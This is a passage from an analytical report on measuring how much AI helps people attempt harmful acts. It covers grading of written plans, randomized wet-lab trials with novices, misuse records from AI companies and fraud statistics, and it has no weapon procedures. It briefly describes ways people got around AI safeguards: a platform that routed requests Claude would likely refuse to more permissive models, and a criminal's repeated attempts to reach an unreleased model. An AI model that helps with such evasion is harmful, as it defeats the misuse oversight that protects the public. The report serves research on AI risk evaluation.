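Counts of critical failures are also hard to convert into chances of success. A protocol with four fatal mistakes and one with seven will both fail if people follow them exactly, but people may notice and correct some mistakes. If they have a 50% chance of correcting each one, the first protocol works about 6% of the time and the second 0.8%, a ratio of 8. If they have a 90% chance, the figures are 66% and 48%, a ratio of 1.4. The value of a better protocol thus depends on its user's skill and persistence, which the grade doesn't measure.

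### Borrowed motives and fixed routes

Volunteers can learn an attacker's goals from a persona like the ones Amazon used, but they won't share those goals, and they go home after six hours. FeldmanHall found that added detail brought people's imaginary choices closer to their real ones, which is some reason to write detailed personas, but the experiments didn't test how well anyone would plan a harmful act.

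Amazon told its graders not to penalize short notes if they were fairly sure the author could have supplied the details with more time. This is fairer to the volunteers, but graders must guess what each one knows. AI could bias that guess in either direction. For example, a fluent plan may hide how little its author understood.

Fixed scenarios also leave out one of an attacker's most important decisions, which is what to attempt. Amazon chose the weapon and target so that plans would be comparable. A real attacker could choose an easier route or give up on a hopeless one, and AI might help a lot or very little with that choice. In the Mythos Preview trial where participants developed their own scenarios, expert graders found that the model sometimes elaborated unworkable ideas instead of challenging them. A study would miss this effect, which lowers the attacker's chances, if it assigned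 a workable idea. It could also miss uplift on easier routes if it assigned a very hard one.

### What the graders can judge

Rubrics give points for what their writers expected to see in an answer. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on an automated virology task, compared with 0.81 for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric rewarded, and doesn't believe the newer model was less capable. In human trials, a rubric that gives points for detail would favor the AI arm if AI makes people write more. Zhang and colleagues found that AI added about 38 words per answer and made people more likely to use step-by-step lists.

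Such habits could also show graders who used AI. Amazon's staff removed remarks like "the LLM told me" before grading, but they couldn't remove every trace of the model's style. Researchers could check for this by asking graders to guess which arm each plan came from.

Some rubrics have gaps by design. The experts who wrote the one for the Beam trial left out several key features because a complete list might help an attacker. This precaution is sensible, but it means a high score would not show that a plan was complete. Zhang and colleagues created a gap by mistake when they left part of the instructions for the long virology task out of the version they gave to people, so they graded people on seven criteria in that part and AI systems on ten.

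Refusals are similarly hard to interpret. Two of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested alone on that task refused most or all of the requests. The researchers scored each refusal as zero, which lowered the average for AI alone. This scoring suits a test of the product that the public can use, but in a test of what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards, it counts a refusal as a lack of ability.

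Expert graders also disagree. In Amazon's study, the technical experts gave AI-assisted biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while the operational experts gave them 19.6%. The two panels assessed different aspects of an attack, but this question was about the whole plan, so they should have been estimating the same thing. Adding more graders to each panel would make its average more stable but wouldn't show which panel was right.

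Judging by past plots, some of the estimates were badly calibrated. The technical experts gave AI-assisted chemical plans an 11% chance of releasing the weapon and an 11% chance of mass casualties, which implies that nearly every release would injure or kill at least 100 people. Gupta and colleagues cite a database in which 214 of 387 chemical plots led to the use of a weapon, and only 11 of those 214, about one in 20, caused that many casualties. Many of the real plots were probably less ambitious than the scenario, but this probably explains only part of the gap.

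Such errors would distort the risk ratio if they were proportionally larger in one arm. That could happen if graders were easily impressed by confident, well-organized writing, which AI readily produces.

### The reply that nobody can test an attack

Gupta and colleagues concede that their experts' estimates are "projective", since nobody carried out a plan. They consider this unavoidable, because nobody can ever be allowed to carry out such an attack, and argue that the field has to develop better proxies.

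Nobody will ever run a trial that checks Prentice's conditions for a real weapon, and rejecting all evidence from plans would leave developers with less to go on. But without such a trial, a plan's grade may still be a poor estimate of danger, which is a reason to test the weaker steps in the argument where that is safe.

Researchers could ask people to write protocols for harmless procedures, have experts predict which would work, and then test them in a laboratory. If AI-assisted protocols failed more often than the experts predicted, grades for weapons plans would probably overstate uplift too. Trials in which people handle harmless materials can also show whether AI helps them as they work. Neither approach would reproduce an attacker's motives, but both would replace some of the experts' guesses with experimental results.

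Computer simulation is another option. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which OpenAI's model had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes. This covers more of the work than a written plan does, but no person takes part, so it measures what the model can do alone in a well-equipped facility rather than uplift. OpenAI also hasn't set a threshold yet for a concerning result.

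## Weapons-related trials in a working laboratory

A good plan is useful only to someone who can carry it out. Wet-lab trials test that ability by giving volunteers harmless work that requires some of the same skills as making a biological weapon. These trials avoid the guesswork of grading plans, but the volunteers still face no real stakes.

### 153 novices and five tasks

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial of this kind, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The funders, which included the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

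Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before random assignment. Participants could then attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. The 76 people in the control arm could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools. The 77 in the AI arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

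Participants worked on five harmless tasks. The core sequence consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and it stood in for building a virus from scratch. The researchers gave participants goals, but participants had to find their own procedures and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

Two coordinators mixed the samples from both arms before assessment, so the scientists who measured them couldn't tell who had used AI. The preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks. The researchers lowered the target for one task after the trial because the supplies they had provided made the original target too hard to reach, but they didn't yet know who was in which arm.

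| Task | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| Whole core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the control arm and four in the AI arm completed the core sequence, a risk ratio of 0.79. The AI arm did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI arm also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in growing cells was 17 points and statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable because people who keep attending with AI may differ from people who keep attending without it.

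Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps follow one another and anyone who gets started on a task can also be counted at every later step. A better analysis used only the furthest step each person reached and gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI had helped people progress.

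### Nine successes and a surprised panel

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out an effect of AI. Two more in the AI arm would have given it the higher success rate, 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI greatly reducing success or more than doubling it.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, expecting 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core sequence. Those rates would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the control arm's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%).

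The researchers also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in people's skill. They estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in this range.) For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both estimates are above 1 because the model also uses the tasks on which the AI arm did better. Pooling the tasks is reasonable if AI affects them in similar ways, but five tasks are too few to check this well, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

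Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists tried to predict them. The table gives median forecasts reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
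| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters' overall medians imply an uplift of 15 percentage points, or a risk ratio of about 2.3. The trial is good evidence against a 15-point uplift, because by a standard calculation the true difference between the arms was probably between −10 and +7 points. It is poor evidence against a ratio of 2.3, which lies inside the trial's interval. The forecasters' clearest error was expecting too many novices to succeed at all. The virologists made the worst forecasts of the success rates, but their medians imply a ratio of about 1.3, almost the same as the statistical model's estimate.

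After 65 of the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would thus only about double their original estimate, partly because the estimate also covers accidental leaks, which don't depend on novices with chatbots.

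### Wages, supplies and closed doors

Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus "upon completion of the protocol". Hong and colleagues don't say whether completion meant succeeding at the tasks or staying until the end. Elsewhere, people count as having completed the intervention if they attended at least 35 sessions or succeeded at all five tasks, so the bonus may have rewarded attendance. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, but that doesn't show that they worked as hard as someone who desperately wants the result.

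The table lists the main differences from a real attack and the direction in which each probably distorts the measured uplift.

| In the trial | For a real attacker | Measured uplift is probably |
|---|---|---|
| Wage, and a bonus that may have rewarded attendance | Strong reasons to persist after failures | Too low if AI rewards effort, too high if it replaces effort |
| No danger and nothing to hide | Conversations with an AI service may leave evidence | Too high |
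| No safety classifiers | Leading AI services may refuse to help | Too high |
| No questions to other people | Could post on forums or send emails | Too high |
| No study between sessions | Could read for months | Too high |
| Equipment and supplies provided | Has to obtain them unnoticed | Wrong in an unknown direction |
| Four hours of AI training, eight weeks of work | Could practice for much longer | Too low |

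The researchers blocked email and messaging and let participants read forums but not post on them. This handicapped the control arm more, since participants with AI could still ask a model questions. How realistic these restrictions were depends on the attacker, because one who was afraid to ask anyone for help would be in much the same position as the participants. The ban on home study probably also hurt the control arm more, because searching and reading take longer than getting an answer from a chatbot.

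The effect of providing equipment is harder to predict. Outside the trial, people would have to obtain their own supplies. If AI doesn't help them do this, the extra step shrinks the difference in success rates between the arms but not the ratio. If AI does help, the trial missed part of the uplift.

The trial also can't establish whether using AI more helps more. Participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. Participants who ran into trouble probably also asked more questions, which would hide some of the benefit of asking.

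In a post on lessons from the trial, written by one of its co-authors, METR (2026) argues that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects. The post pays particular attention to how they might understate them. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Outside developers might also take months to build tools that make a model more useful. These are good reasons to expect more uplift for someone who practices for a year. But for a novice with eight weeks and the models of mid-2025, most of the identifiable biases favored the AI arm, which makes its poor results on the core sequence more informative.

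### Wrong advice from 2025 models

In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and from RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a re-analysis of the AI arm's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The paper concentrates on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right components from a list and a method for combining them before any hands-on work. Participants can make both choices correctly at a computer, so a language model should be most useful here.

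Only 29 people in the AI arm used components and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis gave a success rate of 21% because it compared the same 12 successes with the 56 people who appeared ready for the hands-on step, having requested the right components. This lower rate made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong components, and the notebooks showed that a large number used the wrong ones in their last attempt.

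The models often gave incorrect advice, which explains part of the disappointing result, though how much is uncertain. If all 60 people who requested any components had chosen correctly, and had then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who actually did choose correctly, about 25 would have succeeded. That is 32% of the AI arm instead of 16%, compared with 18% of the control arm. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Hands-on difficulty still mattered, since 17 of the 29 failed even with a workable approach.

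These counts cover only the AI arm. People in the control arm may have made just as many wrong choices, and Hong and colleagues found that participants in the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates. The re-analysis helps explain why AI didn't help more, but it doesn't raise the estimate of how much the 2025 models helped.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift, which seems likely. But better advice is only part of what a novice needs, and no randomized wet-lab trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected just 7% of an AI arm to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their 2026 forecasts fell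 between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range for a group whose median forecast for the first trial had been 27%. They made these forecasts before the re-analysis appeared.

Britain's AI Security Institute has run its own laboratory studies but has published few of the results. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to AI. Without a control arm's success rate, that finding does not show whether AI gave any uplift. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the control arm succeeded at growing cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult.

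UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a firmer figure for written work. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's article describes this as almost five times more likely, but odds and probabilities are different. If 20% of the control arm could write a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 would put the AI arm at 54%, which is 2.7 times the share. That gain is still large, like the one Zhang and colleagues found on question sets, and it makes the modest laboratory result more striking.

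### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller trial took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center best known for nuclear weapons. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a common, harmless procedure that takes about three days. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Each participant could try the procedure twice.

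| Result | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| A laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Chance alone would put the AI arm at least this far ahead on the first attempt about a quarter of the time. For confirmed products, it would do so half the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The control arm failed more often on the first attempt, so it probably got more help, which would make the measured uplift too small.

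The Los Alamos researchers don't consider the lack of statistical significance the pilot's main weakness. They argue that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, because participants differ so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success is hard to measure. They would rather watch people closely, record every kind of mistake at each stage, and work out how AI changes what people do.

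Their own observations show the value of this approach by revealing problems that a success rate would have missed. In early tests, they used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, and its interruptions distracted people. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem with the equipment, but its long answers slowed people down. In the re-analysis of the Active Site trial, the researchers also noticed the wrong components by reading notebooks and conversations.

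Description can't replace a comparison, though. A developer that has promised to act when a model "significantly" helps novices needs an estimate of how many more of them succeed, and observing ten people can't provide one. An observer who sees a chatbot give good advice also can't tell whether the user would have found the same advice online. The Active Site study had both a randomized comparison and detailed records, and the records were more useful because the comparison had produced a result to explain.

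The Los Alamos paper also suggests a rule of thumb for how many people should use AI in a study. If a dedicated attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the AI arm should have at least 100 people, on the grounds that researchers want to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up is different from the chance of succeeding. Even if both were 1%, a group of 100 would have no successes 37% of the time.

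Its advice on difficulty is more useful. Few people in the control arm should be able to do the task, or there is little room for AI to help. The pilot task was too easy by this standard, while the Active Site core sequence was so hard that almost everyone failed with or without AI. To make an ordinary task harder, the Los Alamos researchers propose obstacles such as limited time, missing supplies or mislabeled samples. Some attackers would face such obstacles, but if researchers choose them because AI is good at diagnosing them, the study will overstate the uplift for attackers with different problems.

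### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill or judgment that people gain through experience and struggle to put into words. If novices fail mostly because they lack it, a chatbot that gives perfect written instructions may not help them much. The Los Alamos researchers think a lack of skill, more than a lack of information, is often the main barrier for untrained people. Hong and colleagues found some support for this. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show movements that are hard to describe. During the trial, AI users also became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped.

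Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole protocol in weeks to months, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only the basic skills, so society shouldn't count on inexperience for protection. They also note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and that thousands of students, including high schoolers, enter a biological engineering competition each year.

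Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most students learn it from teachers who correct their mistakes. The Active Site control arm is better evidence about people working alone, and it partly supports Jia and colleagues. In that arm, 55% managed to grow cells without a mentor or AI, although this was supposed to depend on skills that people learn from a mentor. Far fewer completed the whole sequence, but the trial's 156 hours equal only about four weeks of full-time work. By Jia and colleagues' timetable, many novices would need longer than that to run a complex protocol reliably. The trial therefore doesn't show what a patient beginner could do in a year.

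The 2025 models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on technique, and didn't raise the success rate at DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty was analytical. These results don't fit the idea that AI can supply information but not skill. Wrong advice from the models probably explains part of the pattern. If so, better models could add the most uplift in the analytical steps, while the hands-on steps would increasingly limit how many people finish.

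### Novices or experts

Both trials recruited novices, which some critics think was the wrong population. An expert can ask a precise question, recognize a bad answer and act on a good one, so a new model might help experts well before it helps novices. If so, trials that test only novices would reveal the danger late. Some past biological attackers also had advanced scientific training.

The main reason to study novices is that they far outnumber trained people. The invented example below assumes that one person in two million would attempt an attack, whatever their training.

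| | Novices | Trained biologists |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 million | 100,000 |
| People who would attempt an attack | 50 | 0.05 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.01% | 10% |
| Expected successes without AI | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Chance of success with AI | 0.05% | 20% |
| Expected successes with AI | 0.025 | 0.01 |

Without AI, the two groups are equally dangerous. AI adds four times as much expected harm through novices as through biologists, even though a novice's chance of success is still tiny. If AI helped only the biologists, they would account for all the added harm. The comparison would also change if one group were more likely to attempt an attack.

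A trial the size of Active Site's would almost certainly miss the novice uplift in this example. If each novice had a 0.05% chance of success, an AI arm of 77 people would have no successes 96% of the time. The effect on biologists would be easier to detect, but a conventional trial would still need about 200 of them in each arm to have an 80% chance of finding a rise from 10% to 20%.

Experts might also get more out of the same model than novices. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested 2026 models without human partners. The models rarely chose the right next experiment, but one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist could often supply such a hint, while a novice might not know that one was needed. But experts can already do much of the work unaided, so AI adds less on routine tasks.

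No published randomized wet-lab trial appears to have measured AI uplift among experts. METR explains that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define when the research is new, and that such work needs stricter oversight because the results could be dangerous. It recommends starting pilot studies now because the designs will take several attempts to get right.

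## Evidence from real attacks and recorded misuse

Real criminals can make a fortune or go to prison, but volunteers in an uplift trial face no such stakes. Records of how criminals use AI therefore cover the motives, money and danger that experiments leave out. But these records have no control group and include only the cases somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many criminals tried and failed.

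### What AI companies find in their logs

AI companies can observe misuse unusually well because people type their plans into the companies' products. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company gets leads from detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then read the activity to work out what the user was doing. There is little doubt in these cases that someone used AI, but it is much less certain what difference the AI made.

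Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, judged by the speed, scale and depth of the attack. In one case, a lone French-speaking hacktivist tracked 42 organizations, mostly connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14. Anthropic believes that campaigns like this would have required many skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible, but its investigators never saw the same person work without AI, so there is no baseline for the one-in-three success rate. The programmers in METR's first trial also made confident estimates of how much AI helped them, and they were wrong about the direction of the effect.

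The cases are better evidence of how real attackers behave. A group in Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Few volunteers would be as persistent. If people who put in more effort get more help from AI, trials with volunteers could understate uplift for people like these, but such people would presumably also work hard without AI.

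Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so these examples probably exaggerate what an average criminal achieves with AI. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is broader but still includes only people who were caught.

More careful attackers are harder to detect. One platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude sent biology requests to more permissive models when Claude was likely to refuse them. Anthropic's logs would therefore lack the requests that most concerned the company. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may leave no company logs.

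According to CyberInsider, Google's September 2026 report also drew on evidence from victims, through its subsidiary Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, as well as on activity that Google detected on its own platforms. In less than six hours, one criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large operation to steal login details. That is fast, but speed alone doesn't show how much more the criminal stole by using AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes a growing shift from simple prompts to autonomous systems like these agents.

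### Influence operations and their audiences

Influence operations leave public traces, so investigators can at least estimate how many people the operations reached. Anthropic and OpenAI use the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category 6. OpenAI rated the first and last operations in the table, and Anthropic rated the others.

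| Operation | Evidence of reach | Category |
|---|---|---|
| China-linked campaign against OpenAI | Little or no engagement, on one platform | 1 |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising company | Little engagement with most of at least 8,913 articles | 2 |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Sympathetic channels on several platforms spread the content | 3 |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Daily FM broadcasts, repeated by local news outlets | 4 |
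| Russian front organization in Latin America | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The operations with the widest reach had resources besides AI. The Central African operation had a radio station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created. The Latin American one had a supposed research center whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. Yet its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it. They may have used other companies' models for that, which OpenAI couldn't see.

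Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. One publication had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that number doesn't show how many people read the articles.

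People who see the content also don't necessarily change their minds. An earlier operation's 50 YouTube videos drew about 255,000 views, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them. An estimate of real influence needs to account for both exposure, which the Breakout Scale measures, and changes in opinion, which the persuasion experiments measure among people who have already agreed to pay attention.

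### Fraud statistics and the missing comparison

Official statistics cover far more cases than the AI companies' reports do. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion. It linked about 22,000 of them to AI, with losses of roughly $893 million. AI-related complaints made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the losses, and their average loss was about twice that of other complaints.

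The count depends on what victims put in their complaints. Victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote a polished email, so the FBI probably misses many cases. Other victims may mention AI because a fake investment claimed to use it. The larger average loss could also reflect the kinds of fraud in which people notice AI.

Even perfect identification of AI use would not reveal uplift. Suppose investigators knew that criminals had used AI in exactly 40% of successful frauds. The risk ratio would depend on how many of all attempts, including failures, used AI:

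| Share of all attempts that used AI | Success rate with AI divided by success rate without |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7 |
| 40% | 1 |
| 60% | 0.4 |

The same record of successful frauds could exist whether AI helped criminals a lot, made no difference, or made them worse at fraud. Knowing the number of attempts would narrow this down, but skilled criminals might adopt AI first, just as better-off nurses were more likely to take estrogen, so a higher success rate among AI users could reflect their skill.

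The companies' records can provide some details that the statistics lack. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of dating apps. The personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users over two weeks. The studio also paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media to make the apps seem genuine.

The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed considered forced labor cheaper than AI for such conversations, but this studio found it worthwhile to have about three AI profiles for every real person. However, it sold in-app coins rather than persuading people to invest their savings, and Anthropic gives no figure for users' losses.

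### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service attributed the theft to a North Korean group. Binance's investigators found that the hackers had prepared for months. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's internal AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

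Few dispute that the hackers hijacked an AI tool, but people disagree about whether that makes this an AI-enabled theft. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post in November 2026 that the other steps needed no AI, and that the novelty was the victim's AI, not the attacker's.

This one theft is about seven times as large as all the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures for 2025, so statistics on AI crime depend heavily on whether it is counted as an AI crime or an ordinary theft. Neither classification measures the uplift, which is the difference between what the hackers stole and what they would have stolen if Binance had not had the tool.

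There is some evidence about that alternative. In February 2025, the FBI blamed the same group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, so it was already capable of very large thefts. It might have found another way to the engineers' devices, or the AI tool might have got it past an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped it. An ordinary uplift study wouldn't settle this either, because it gives the AI system to the attacker and leaves the victim's defenses unchanged.

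### Base rates from past attacks

Terrorism researchers compile databases of plots from news reports, court files and similar records. These databases provide a base rate, the share of past plots that reached a given result without modern AI. In the database of chemical plots that Gupta and colleagues cite, 2.8% of plots killed or injured at least 100 people. If the database missed an equal number of plots that collapsed unnoticed, the true rate would be 1.4%. Police also stopped some plots that might have worked, so the rate could have been higher without their intervention. A base rate like this can help identify wildly optimistic or pessimistic forecasts, but not a modest change caused by AI.

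Individual cases show why plots fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan, including trained scientists, and by some estimates up to a billion dollars. In the early 1990s it repeatedly attempted biological attacks but apparently harmed nobody, in one case because its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. In 1995, though, it used a nerve agent to kill at least 13 people on the Tokyo subway.

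For a 2011 report, Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo. The cult's history supports their view that chemical weapons were easier for it than biological ones, and that making an agent and spreading it effectively are separate problems. It also suggests that real stakes can make people perform worse. Aum expected a police raid and made its last batch in a hurry, so the nerve agent was impure and the attack probably killed fewer people. Volunteers in a well-equipped laboratory lack Aum's determination, but they also don't have to rush or hide.

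In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a government scientist who had long worked with the bacterium, but he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, one expert succeeded where a rich organization had failed. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they support studying uplift among experts as well as novices.

The five biology cases that Anthropic describes involved working scientists. None was an attack, and Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. In one, a user had Claude draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. In another, safeguards confined a bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that most of the help was clerical. Saving a trained scientist time is a kind of uplift, but these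 cases provide no estimate of how much closer it would bring anyone to a weapon.

### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

On January 1, 2025, a US Army Special Forces soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck as it exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police released questions he had asked ChatGPT, including some about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warnings against harmful activity.

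In May 2025, Guy Bartkus killed himself and injured four people with a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. In a criminal complaint against another man, federal investigators wrote that records from an AI chat program showed Bartkus researching explosives. They also accused the man of supplying Bartkus with large amounts of explosive material.

These records show that both men consulted a chatbot, but not that either would have failed without it. Livelsberger had military training, and Bartkus allegedly had a human accomplice. To establish uplift in such a case, investigators would have to show that the attacker used a particular answer, couldn't easily have found it elsewhere, and needed it for the attack to work. Chat logs and search histories can help with the first two points, but investigators usually have to guess at the third.

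### Comparing the records with the experiments

The harms for which experiments find the most uplift may not be the ones with the most recorded misuse. Fraud is common because many people want money, while few people want to carry out a biological attack and even fewer can. Even if AI made a biological attack ten times as likely to succeed and a fraud only 1.1 times as likely, the records would still contain far more fraud.

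Experiments match recorded misuse reasonably well where researchers and criminals use AI in similar ways. Phishing experiments suggest that AI's main advantage is producing personalized messages cheaply, and Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to automate much of its phishing. The match is worse for political persuasion. Experiments find the largest effects in conversations, whereas most of the influence operations in the companies' reports published articles and posts. The small audiences of these operations support the view that reaching people is harder than persuading them, but they don't refute the experiments.

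The absence of known AI-assisted biological attacks is weak evidence against uplift, because such attacks would be rare even if AI made them much more likely. Suppose that without AI there would be one mass-casualty biological attack every 50 years on average, and that AI raises the rate to one every five years. The chance of two years without an attack is 96% at the lower rate and 67% at the higher one. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 41% after two years without an attack.

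## Sounder designs for uplift studies

Researchers who run uplift studies already know many of the studies' weaknesses. Paskov and colleagues identified nine problems from their 16 interviews and matched them with nine remedies. The problems are choosing a realistic task, choosing a control arm, recruiting suitable people, accounting for differences in participants' AI skills, keeping the model unchanged, keeping AI away from the control arm, dealing with participants' expectations, documenting the study and interpreting it later. The remedies include shared libraries of tasks, agreed conventions for control arms, AI training for participants, guaranteed access to fixed model versions, and comparisons between users when a company releases a product to some of them earlier than others.

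Stakes get little attention beyond a concern about volunteers' motives and a footnote on incentives. None of the nine remedies involves varying the stakes, so researchers could adopt all of them and still not know whether uplift depends on the stakes.

### Randomizing stakes as well as AI access

Researchers can directly measure how stakes change the effect of AI access by assigning both at random. This factorial design has four groups: people with and without AI, at low and high stakes.

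Money is the easiest stake to vary. Researchers could also deduct part of a prize for each failed attempt, to imitate scarce materials, or hold random inspections that end the attempt, to imitate the pressure to finish before somebody notices. None of this reproduces the threat of prison, but testing several levels of stakes can show how uplift changes as the stakes rise. Low-stakes results for a task deserve more trust if uplift barely changes as the prize rises from $10 to $1,000, and less if it changes a lot.

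The main obstacle is the number of people required. A standard approximation for comparing two success rates is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

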